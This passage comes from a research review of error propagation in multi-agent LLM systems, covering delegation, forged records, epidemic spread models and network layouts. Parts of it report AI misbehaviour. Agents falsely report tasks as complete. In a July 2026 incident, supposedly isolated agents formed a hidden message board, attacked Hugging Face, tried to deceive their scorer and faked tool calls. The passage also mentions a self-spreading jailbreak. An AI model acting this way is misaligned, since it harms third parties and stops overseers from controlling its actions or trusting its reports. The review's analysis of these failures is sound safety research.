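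The experiment also forced the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code, the researchers removed its file tools. Codex has no such setting, so they instructed the orchestrator to delegate and checked in each trial that it did. Sub-agents are recommended for searching many files in both products, which makes the arrangement realistic, but in ordinary use an orchestrator could open a suspicious file itself. The error rates apply to work the orchestrator delegates completely, and the study does not measure how often that happens.

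The effect also appeared in small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. In total, orchestrators made no errors in 59 direct readings but 32 errors in 60 delegated ones. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. Forged documents that gave the reader explicit orders failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgeries that succeeded looked like ordinary records.

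### What a summary leaves out

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. An agent may summarise a file accurately and still omit this record.

Claude Code lets researchers read the reports that sub-agents send back. Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it opened the stacked forgeries itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. The orchestrator adopted the false claim in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the problem (64%), and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%). Including the warning seems to have helped, but it worked less well than opening the file directly.

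This comparison doesn't prove that the missing provenance caused the errors, because Haiku may have left it out mainly in cases that were harder anyway. The results for the gloss add to this doubt. Only 55 of those reports kept the provenance, and the orchestrator made four errors in those runs and 16 in the other 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wang and Mannby propose that delegation removes the occasion to check. With the stacked forgeries, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this suppressed verification and label it a hypothesis, since delegation changes what the orchestrator sees as well as how many steps it takes. They have not run a proper test, which would keep the delegation the same and either force or forbid one look at the original record. In Claude Code, the orchestrator had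 also lost its file tools, so part of the drop in checking comes from the design of the experiment.

Whether a model adopts an error also depends on how the error arrives. Models adopted the same false report in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. A sub-agent's report usually arrives as a tool result, which models may treat as fact.

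### A receiver with only one report

Wang and Mannby then simulated a chain in which the last agent had no evidence of its own. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, the worker wrote a report, and an aggregator answered the question from that report. The aggregator saw neither the attacker's message nor the source. They tested five models in this setup, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

The aggregators made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the worker had accepted the false claim, they repeated it in 751 of 757 cases, an acceptance probability of 0.99. The design nearly guarantees such a high rate, because the question had two possible answers and the only evidence supported the wrong one.

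When the aggregators also received the source record, they made none of these errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as misled as before. The aggregators' earlier errors therefore came from a lack of evidence rather than poor judgement.

They also tested defences in a real product, using a setup in which 15 of 40 delegated runs ended in an error. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to three. Adding a verifier told only that the store might be unreliable reduced it to one, though the difference between three and one is too small to be meaningful. When the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 runs. The general warning looks worthwhile on these figures because it adds only one sentence to a prompt, but it might also lead an agent to reject genuine corrections, which a count of accepted forgeries does not measure.

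### From a wrong number to an approved report

In a longer chain, each agent can turn an error into something new. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher, the only agent with the company filings, extracted figures from them. An analyst then calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency.

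After the researcher had finished, a program altered two or three of its figures, changing amounts of money by 15–40%. It planted 346 errors across 140 questions. In Singh and Pawar's example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the altered figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

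GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, found 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference values found 91.9% in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the final report. Together they missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report.

Singh and Pawar describe this as a Markov process with four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. They then placed a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gate is a program that compares numbers with reference values and notes corrections for the next agent. If the gate at handoff $k$ catches a share $d_k$ of the errors, the escape probability is $s_k = 1 - d_k$. The measured values were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and the model predicts that an error survives all three gates with probability

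$$s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%.$$

These probabilities describe the gates rather than the agents, so an $s_3$ of 89.3% does not mean that the reviewer adopts 89.3% of the wrong claims it receives.

The multiplication also assumes that an error which has escaped one gate is no harder than others for the next gate to catch. The data contradict this. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so they missed 23.1%, more than twice the predicted share. Some errors are simply difficult for this kind of check, whichever gate applies it. (Only 16.2% of the planted errors were still in the final reports, which suggests that some disappeared without any gate catching them.)

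The jump in escape probability to 89.3% probably exaggerates how hard errors are to detect in prose. The reported rates appear to be shares of all 346 planted errors, but corrections at the earlier gates had already removed most of them, leaving about a quarter in the writer's text. If a gate can catch only the errors still present, the third gate caught about 43% of those it could have caught, compared with 78% for the first and 74% for the second. Detection does get harder once the numbers have been written up as prose, but by much less than the escape probabilities imply.

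Without any gates, the share of planted errors still present fell from 96.8% at the start to 60.7% in the final report. Detection may therefore have declined partly because the later texts contained fewer of the errors.

Gates at every handoff left far fewer errors than a single check at the end, which left 58.4%. The design of the comparison favours early gates, because the final check could flag an error but not correct it. Even with early gates, the next agent dropped the wrong number without inserting the right one in 87 of 266 cases.

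### Chains that remove errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains on ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved version. They split every answer into single claims and checked these against verified facts. They then combined the results with a judge model's opinion to calculate a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

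| | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The longer chains removed more unsupported claims but also lost more accuracy. Tracking individual claims from one agent to the next helps explain this. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases the agent spoiled or removed a correct claim. This last outcome is the reverse of an override, because the message was right and the receiver introduced the error.

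The main comparison confounds the choice of model with its position in the chain. The average scores for the three models exactly match those for the three positions, so GPT-5.3 must always have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Scores could improve along the chain partly because Llama scores better than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

A smaller comparison varied the order of the models. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.418 when it wrote first, so being last seems to help, but by less than the main figures suggest. Jamshidi and colleagues also announce tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results from them.

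### Preferences that survive correction

Wang's study, by contrast, found that contamination increased as tasks passed through a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. An output counted as contaminated if it reflected content that Wang had injected. Over 100 runs, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40% at the beginning of the chain to 75% at the end.

Relaying messages cannot produce such a rise on its own, because an agent can inherit an error only from an output that contains it. The later agents may have received the injected content by another route, such as the shared list of tools that Wang describes as a channel for contamination, or the earlier outputs may have contained it in a form that the judge did not detect.

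The injected content in Wang's study included preferences ("always recommend Python"), instructions and styles of speech as well as false facts. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a false capital of France every time, but after ten turns it still followed the injected preference and instruction in all ten runs. An injected way of signing off dropped from nine runs to one. The false capital contradicts the model's training data, but a preference for Python does not, since a user might really have one. False facts still persisted in two models from the Qwen2.5-coder family, so a model trained on the correct fact may still fail to correct a false one.

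### Why some errors grow and others fade

The results conflict less than the words "amplification" and "attenuation" suggest, because the experiments planted different errors and counted different things.

| Study | Error | What later agents saw | Change along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Altered company figures | Previous agent's text | Errors still present fell from 96.8% to 60.7% without gates |
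| Jamshidi and colleagues | Models' own errors on familiar topics | Question and all earlier answers | Hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 |
| Wang | Injected facts, preferences and instructions | Previous agent's output | Contaminated outputs rose from 40% to 75% |
| Wang and Mannby | A misled worker's answer | Worker's report | Aggregators repeated 751 of 757 errors |

Access to independent evidence accounts for much of the difference. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it cannot know who designed the Velra compact. It may have a rough idea of a large company's costs, which is enough to catch an absurd figure but not a wrong but plausible one. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* reports results consistent with this. Groups of agents swung back and forth between beliefs when corrections were too strong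 or came too late, but the swings disappeared when the agents answered factual questions using evidence.

Deleting a doubtful claim lowers a hallucination score even if the claim was true, which is how the score and accuracy could both fall in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. Counting errors also ignores how much depends on each one. In Singh and Pawar's example, one wrong cost led to a wrong growth rate and an invented explanation. The share of errors that survive can therefore fall while the remaining errors do more harm. Xie, Zhu and colleagues argue in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) that small inaccuracies can grow into a false consensus in networks where agents keep reading one another's outputs.

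The payer in the original invoice run was in much the same position as Wang and Mannby's aggregators. It had only the analyst's report to rely on, so it was by far most likely to adopt the report's claims.

### From reliable agents to a reliable system

A developer who has tested every agent separately may conclude that the whole system is reliable. There is a sound argument behind this. If the input from outside is correct, the final output can be wrong only if at least one agent turns a correct input into a wrong output. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ does so. Then

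$$P(\text{final output wrong}) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i,$$

whether or not the agents' errors are independent. Four agents that each fail 1% of the time give a system that fails at most 4% of the time. For twenty such agents the limit is 20%, so reliable parts guarantee much less in a long chain.

The argument assumes that the input is correct, but an old delivery note or a forged record can make it wrong before any agent makes a mistake. Claude Code made no errors in 180 delegated runs over a clean store, but it made 75 errors over a store with stacked forgeries. A developer who tested only with clean data would not see those errors.

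The argument also requires every agent to be reliable, including the cheapest. Haiku accepted the stacked forgeries in 136 of 180 runs, so the system that used it did not meet this condition, however good its orchestrator was. When Opus 5 delegated to another Opus 5, both agents could detect the forgeries and the system made no errors. This supports the argument, but only for forgeries that the strong model can detect.

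Tests of single agents must also resemble the work the agents do in the system, and often they don't. Opus 5 handled the forged files well when it read them directly, but in the system it read Haiku's reports. Good results with one kind of input do not carry over to another. Across 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's unsupported claim tended to be misled most often by a forged document (rank correlation −0.76). In those simulations, Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to the peer and always accepted the forged document.

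A system can also fail when each agent does what its developer asked. A summary can be accurate and still omit the date or source that the next agent needs. Singh and Pawar's reviewer was assigned to check whether the report was internally consistent, and a report built on one false figure can pass that check. The system can then fail because no agent was assigned to compare the final figure with the filing.

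Many developers probably also rely on a strong model at the end of the chain to catch errors the others miss. In Wang and Mannby's simulation, the aggregators caught every error when they had access to the source, but almost none without it.

A developer can still use the argument, but the tests have to run agents in the pairs they will work in, through the real channels and with some faulty inputs. For the invoice system, one test would give the payer a summary that lists 50 units and a warehouse table that lists 40, and count how often it pays.

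## Network shape and the conditions for spread

The agents in the invoice run formed a chain, so each received the false figure once and could not send it back. In other layouts, an agent may read the same false claim in several messages, or get it back from an agent it had told. Whether the claim then dies out or reaches every agent depends partly on the shape of the network. Several research groups have modelled this spread with equations that epidemiologists use for infections.

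### A model taken from epidemiology

Xie and colleagues follow one false claim through a system of $n$ agents that work in rounds. Their model has four parts:

- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ adopts the claim in round $t$.
- $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output, and 0 otherwise. Together these entries form the adjacency matrix $A$.
- $\beta$ is the transmission probability, the chance that one message carrying the claim leads its reader to adopt it. This is much like the acceptance probability, except that it is the same for every link.
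- $\delta$ is the recovery probability, the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim drops it by the next round, for whatever reason.

Suppose agent $i$ has not adopted the claim. Agent $j$ carries it with probability $s_j$, so $j$ leads $i$ to adopt it with probability $\beta s_j$ and fails to do so with probability $1-\beta s_j$. If the agents that $i$ reads act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

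$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - \beta a_{ij} s_j(t)\bigr).$$

In the next round, agent $i$ holds the claim either because it held it before and did not recover, or because it has just adopted it:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr) f_i(t).$$

While the claim is rare, this simplifies. Nearly every agent still lacks the claim, so $1-s_i$ is close to 1. Two neighbours will hardly ever succeed in the same round, so $f_i$ is close to the sum $\beta \sum_j a_{ij}s_j$. Writing all the probabilities as one vector $\mathbf{s}$ and the identity matrix as $I$ gives

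$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Multiplying by the same matrix round after round eventually scales the vector by a roughly constant factor, $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$. If every agent reads $k$ others, it is simply $k$. The error grows at first if the factor exceeds 1, that is, if

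$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

### Five agents in a star, a mesh and a chain

In a two-way star of five agents, the orchestrator reads four workers and each worker reads only the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's adoption probability is twice each worker's, multiplying by $A$ doubles every value, because it replaces the orchestrator's value with the sum of the four workers' values and each worker's value with the orchestrator's. So $\rho = 2$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, each probability is multiplied by $0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.9$ per round. The error dies out slowly, and after three rounds the probabilities are still about 73% of their starting values.

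In a full mesh, each agent reads the other four, so $\rho = 4$ and the factor is $0.5 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.3$. The error grows at first, but in the full equation it levels off when each agent has about a 31% chance of holding the claim, because recoveries then balance new adoptions.

The condition fails to predict spread along a one-way chain of five agents. Influence moves only forward, so multiplying any vector by $A$ five times gives zero. All the eigenvalues of $A$ are therefore zero, and so is $\beta\rho(A)$, however large $\beta$ is. This means the condition predicts decline whenever agents recover at all. But if each agent writes once and $\beta$ is 0.9, an error in the first output still reaches the fifth agent with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

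The paper's own results show that a system can fall below the threshold and still pass an error to almost every agent. According to its appendix, the chain used to test the model has five agents and four links, all pointing forward, so $\rho$ is zero. The chain is therefore below the threshold at the fitted values of $\beta = 0.92$ and $\delta = 0.005$, yet 92% of the agents carried the planted text at the end.

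The spectral radius condition tests whether an error can sustain itself by going round in loops. It is therefore informative only for a communication layout in which the same agents keep reading one another's output for many rounds. An execution graph has no loops, so its spectral radius is always zero, and the useful quantity is instead the product of the acceptance probabilities along each path.

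### Spread in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six open-source frameworks for building agent systems, with three or four agents in each. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. The researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions, then measured the share of agents that used it. In five frameworks every agent used it, and in LangChain an average of 89.2% did. Some systems had a reviewer, but this did not stop the notice from spreading.

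How quickly the notice spread varied with the network's layout. It moved one agent at a time in the chains, reached all the workers together in the stars once the orchestrator had it, and reached everyone in the meshes within three messages.

The high totals are less surprising given that an agent is supposed to follow its standing instructions. In a separate test, the researchers placed a false claim in an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the final product. A plainly stated claim seldom did, except in one combination of framework and task, where it got through in 46.7% of runs. When the message also appealed to company policy, the claim got through in 85–100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32–52% in CrewAI. The links between the agents were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the wording. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star networks, yet with the policy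 wording the claim got through in every LangGraph run.

### Hubs and leaves

An error at the centre, or hub, of a star can pass directly to every worker, but an error at a worker, or leaf, has to pass through the hub first. Xie and colleagues planted the notice at the hub and at a leaf in CrewAI and LangGraph stars. From the hub, it reached 100% in both. From a leaf, it reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

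The direction of this result fits the model, but the size doesn't. In the linearised equations for a star with three workers, a seed at the hub has $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times the effect of a seed at a leaf. A single $\beta$ for all links cannot produce a ratio of 10. One plausible reason for the larger ratio is that workers treat the orchestrator's messages as instructions, while the orchestrator treats theirs as reports it may ignore.

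The leaf figures may also be low for a simpler reason, which is that some leaves never wrote anything. In LangGraph, a worker runs only when the supervisor selects it. One agent out of four is 25%, and both leaf figures are lower than that. If they are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, the leaf often failed to use the notice in its own output. The experiment therefore doesn't separate whether a leaf takes part from whether the hub accepts what it writes.

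### Correcting late

An error is harder to correct late, because the agents have already built on it. If an architect agent picks the wrong data source, for example, the design, the code and the tests may all depend on it by the time another agent objects. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. When they intervened in one workflow at steps 2, 4 and 6, an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous context, respectively, had already accumulated.

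These numbers show that an uncorrected error keeps producing more material, which is almost true by definition, but not that agents resist a late correction more than an early one. Testing that would require giving the agents the same correction at different steps and counting how often the final product was correct. The target also changed from the architect to a quality-assurance agent and back again, so the three cases differed in more than timing.

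Inertia is still plausible. In the invoice system, telling the analyst about the ten missing units prevents the payment if the message arrives before the payer acts, but after that the company has to get its money back.

### What the fitted values measure

To check the equations, Xie and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\delta$ to the average of 20 trials for each layout, with five agents and five rounds.

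| Layout | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Agents carrying the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some backward links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The curves match closely, but the test is easy to pass because each fit uses two adjustable parameters to match four points. The fitted model also starts every agent at the same adoption probability instead of placing the seed at one agent, so a good match provides little evidence about where an error does the most damage.

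The planted text was a meaningless random codeword, and the researchers counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact string. An agent could repeat the codeword but not use it as a premise, so these trials measured copying rather than adoption. The codeword also made no claim that an agent could find false, so the near-zero recovery rates are not evidence that agents fail to correct errors.

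A second set of fits used logs from the attacks with false messages. These fits were generally looser, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.22 in CrewAI to 0.985 in LangChain. The two star networks again differed, with $\beta$ at 0.22 in CrewAI and 0.47 in LangGraph.

The threshold is also misleading when little spreads. When the researchers added a program that checks claims between agents, the final share in LangGraph fell from 80% to 4%. Yet $\beta\rho(A) - \delta$ was still 0.07, so the condition for growth was still met. Because $\delta$ was fitted at zero, any positive $\beta$ would have met it. Growth had only slowed, and at 7% a round it adds up to very little in a short run. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

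### Where agents differ from patients

A claim often changes as it spreads, unlike a virus, which stays more or less the same. In Singh and Pawar's chain, a wrong cost became a story about supply chains. Once the writer left out the original number, an observer tracking only that number would record a recovery, even though the story still depended on it. The exact-match codeword test cannot detect this kind of change.

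The model also assumes that messages, like infections, arrive through separate contacts. With $\beta = 0.2$, four independent messages persuade a reader with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. If the four messages are copies of one note and the reader treats them as such, the probability should stay at 20%. If the reader takes repetition for corroboration, as the models tested by Schuster and colleagues did, it could exceed 59%. The fitted values may reflect some dependence between messages. An agent in the mesh whose four neighbours all carry the codeword repeats it with probability $1 - 0.63^4$, or 84%, which is close to the 92% for a single neighbour in the chain. Perhaps an agent reads its whole context and either picks up the codeword or doesn't, however often it appears.

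*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival epidemic model, points out that in epidemic theory the threshold depends on whether a person meets all their contacts in each round or divides a fixed number of meetings among them. Suppose each of the five agents reads only one randomly chosen neighbour per round. Each row of the matrix then sums to 1, and $\rho$ is 1 for both the star and the mesh. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the error dies out in both. The mesh is more dangerous than the star only if agents read everything the layout lets them read.

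A constant $\beta$ is the hardest assumption to defend. Wang and Mannby's models accepted a false report far more readily from a sub-agent than from a peer, and access to the source also made a large difference. The spread model can account for such differences by giving each link its own transmission probability, $\beta_{ij}$. If these probabilities form a matrix $B$, the condition for spread becomes $\rho(B) > \delta$.

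If the workers in the five-agent star accept 90% of the orchestrator's errors and it accepts only 5% of theirs, then $\rho(B) = \sqrt{4 \times 0.9 \times 0.05}$, or about 0.42. This is below a recovery rate of 0.5, so the error eventually dies out. Using the average of the two probabilities for every link would give 0.95 and predict growth. Even below the threshold, though, an error by the orchestrator misleads each worker with probability 0.9 in the next round. In a system that pays invoices, this immediate effect matters far more than whether the error eventually dies out.

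A self-replicating prompt is an input that leads a model to include the same text in its output, so that the next agent to read that output receives it too. The prompt contains an instruction to pass it on, whereas an ordinary false claim spreads because it seems useful for the task. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* cites Agent Smith, an experiment in which a jailbreak, an input that makes a model disregard its safety training, spread among agents that process images as well as text and interact in random pairs. The experiment shows that such spread is possible under those conditions, but it gives no rate for agents that exchange work reports in a fixed layout.

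### The figure of 17.2

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that errors are amplified 17.2 times when agents work independently and 4.4 times when an orchestrator coordinates them, a result often cited in discussions of network shape. The study's success rates show that the first figure cannot mean 17 times as many failures.

The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Its 2026 revision distinguishes two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor is the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. The 17.2 figure is a trace-level factor. The third column of the table below is calculated from the average success rates in the second.

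| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Star | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Star with links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.87 times as often. The paper puts the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what these averages yield.

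*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how easily the two measures get mixed up. It proves that if $n$ agents each fail independently with probability $p$ and any failure spoils the result, the team fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent, since $1-(1-p)^n \leq np$. It then compares this ratio with 17.2 and 4.4. The main configurations in the scaling study had at most four agents, so a true failure ratio of 17.2 would exceed the bound.

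It is also unclear what the trace-level factor measures. It is by far the highest for the independent agents, even though they exchange no messages and the study records no coordination failures for them. The factor had no detectable effect of its own on success once the regression included the other measures of coordination ($p = 0.658$). However, the regression could hardly have isolated such an effect, because the study uses a single value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks.

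With an orchestrator, the rate of logical contradictions was 9.1%, compared with 12.3–18.7% at baseline, and the rate of omitted context was 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2%. Independent agents showed no such improvement. A hub such as an orchestrator can catch errors by comparing several reports, although it can also mislead every agent when it is wrong.

Whether a team helps depends mostly on the task. The star raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a star and to 17.0% with independent agents. The tests used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

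### When an agent or a message is faulty

Two studies introduced faults into multi-agent systems and reached opposite rankings of the network layouts. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made agents faulty by permanently rewriting their profiles or injecting errors, in systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents unchanged but withheld, delayed or corrupted the messages between them. They carried out more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks with three model configurations.

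| Layout | Drop in accuracy with faulty agents (2024) | Success with faulty messages (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.72% | 3.3% |
| Flat, agents as peers | 10.54% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.51% | 3.2% |

The hierarchy did best in the 2024 study and worst, by a small margin, in the 2026 study, partly because an agent that writes nonsense is a different fault from a message that never arrives. But in both studies, a layout did better when it gave the deciding agent more than one way to get the information it needed. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top of the hierarchy received answers from several agents that had done the same subtask, so it could set a bad one aside. In the 2026 study, the flat layout gave the deciding agent a second route to the evidence.

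Zhou and colleagues traced this effect to the point where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. When they withheld the evidence at this handoff, the flat layout's advantage was about 66.5 percentage points, and when they corrupted it, the advantage was 41 to 42 points. The advantage was below 0.7 points when they interfered as an agent requested work or as a tool's result came back. In runs that all the layouts had in common, switching to the flat layout rescued 19–27% of the failures, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

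The second route to the evidence has to be separate from the first, because recovery failed when the same fault reached every route. This would happen, for example, if two analysts read the same old note.

Damaged messages can also be hard to notice. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

This exposes a gap in the spread model but does not refute it. In the model, an extra link can only carry the error, because recovery does not depend on what an agent's neighbours know. In a real system, the same link can also bring the correct figure. Its effect depends on what the new neighbour has read, which the adjacency matrix does not record. The link probably makes the payer safer if the neighbour has read the warehouse table, but it makes matters worse if the neighbour has read only the analyst's summary.

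### Spread in live systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the layout and introduced the fault deliberately. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examines conditions closer to ordinary use. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory setting, some as ordinary users would and some as attackers. The agents had email, chat accounts, files, a command line and memory that lasted between sessions. The study documents eleven cases, and the observed behaviour includes unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. In several cases, agents reported that a task was finished when the system's state showed otherwise. This exploratory study shows that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but it cannot establish how often they happen or which layout would have prevented them.

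The largest case on record happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cyber-security test, each supposedly isolated from the others. Many of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared software service, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. A researcher from Redwood Research took part in the work.

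According to the records, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. The board had no official coordinator, but one agent became a hub. This agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

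The agents' reasons for joining are harder to establish. METR reads their written reasoning as showing that they thought the attack would help the group cheat on the test, and that they were inclined to help their peers. This fits the idea that the plan spread through messages. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they might have arrived at similar plans separately. Testing this would require rerunning comparable agents without the board, which METR could not do because it had no access to the main model. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate could explain the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training.

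The rising number of participants doesn't show that agents persuaded one another to join the board either. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number would have grown even without persuasion. Fitting a transmission probability to that growth would wrongly attribute these new arrivals to persuasion.

The agents also shared a false belief that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their work went into deceiving this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The belief came at least partly from a public paper about the test, which many agents could have read for themselves, so the paper may have been a common cause. But the agent that started the board also told a newcomer that the scorer was strict about how answers were obtained, so the belief may also have spread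 from agent to agent. Both probably happened, and the published account doesn't show how much each contributed.

The agents in this incident were designed to have no links to one another, so the adjacency matrix $A$ of the intended network was all zeros and its spectral radius was zero. The links that mattered were ones the agents made themselves. To calculate a threshold, a developer therefore has to take $A$ from records of what agents actually read, and those records can be incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, though as far as METR could tell, they did this only in small tests.

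The investigators ran into a version of the same problem. There was too much material for people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often used sub-agents of their own. METR found that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the act.

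## Estimating error risk at each agent

METR had more transcripts than people could read, and a company that runs agents every day has the same problem on a smaller scale. A score for how likely each output is to be wrong would help the company decide which outputs to check first. Such a score estimates the error risk $r_v = P(E_v = 1)$ of each agent $v$, as defined earlier.

### What an agent's own uncertainty measures

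The easiest starting point is the agent's uncertainty about its own output. Ganguly and colleagues use three signals of this uncertainty.

Stated confidence is a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that the agent outputs when prompted to rate its certainty. The agent's uncertainty is then $1-c$.

Sequence probability comes from the model's own calculations. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the $T$ tokens it wrote had probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, their geometric mean is

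$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right),$$

and the uncertainty is $1-s$. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, $s$ is 0.71 and the uncertainty 0.29. Taking the mean keeps a long answer from looking doubtful merely because it is long.

Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model could have written but didn't. At each position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k) \log p_t(k),$$

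where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and the signal is the average over all positions. $H_t$ is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two are equally likely. It can exceed 1, so it needs rescaling before it can serve as a probability. Agreement across repeated runs is another possible signal, but it requires several runs.

None of these signals measures whether the agent's input was true. When the analyst in the invoice run has a note for 50 units in its context, "50" is by far the most probable next token. The sequence probability is therefore high, the entropy is low, and the analyst would probably state high confidence too. Its summary is still wrong because the note was wrong, even though the analyst did its own part almost perfectly.

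Stated confidence is also often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Predictions made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent knew less beforehand, but the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that reviews do worse because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, confidence matched success most closely when the agent was asked to look for bugs.

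Signals from inside the model may indicate error risk better than its output does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success in Bash, SQL and Python tasks from the model's internal activations more accurately than methods that use only the output. Like Naagarajan and Streif's activation baseline, this method requires access to the model's internals.

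### SAUP and UProp

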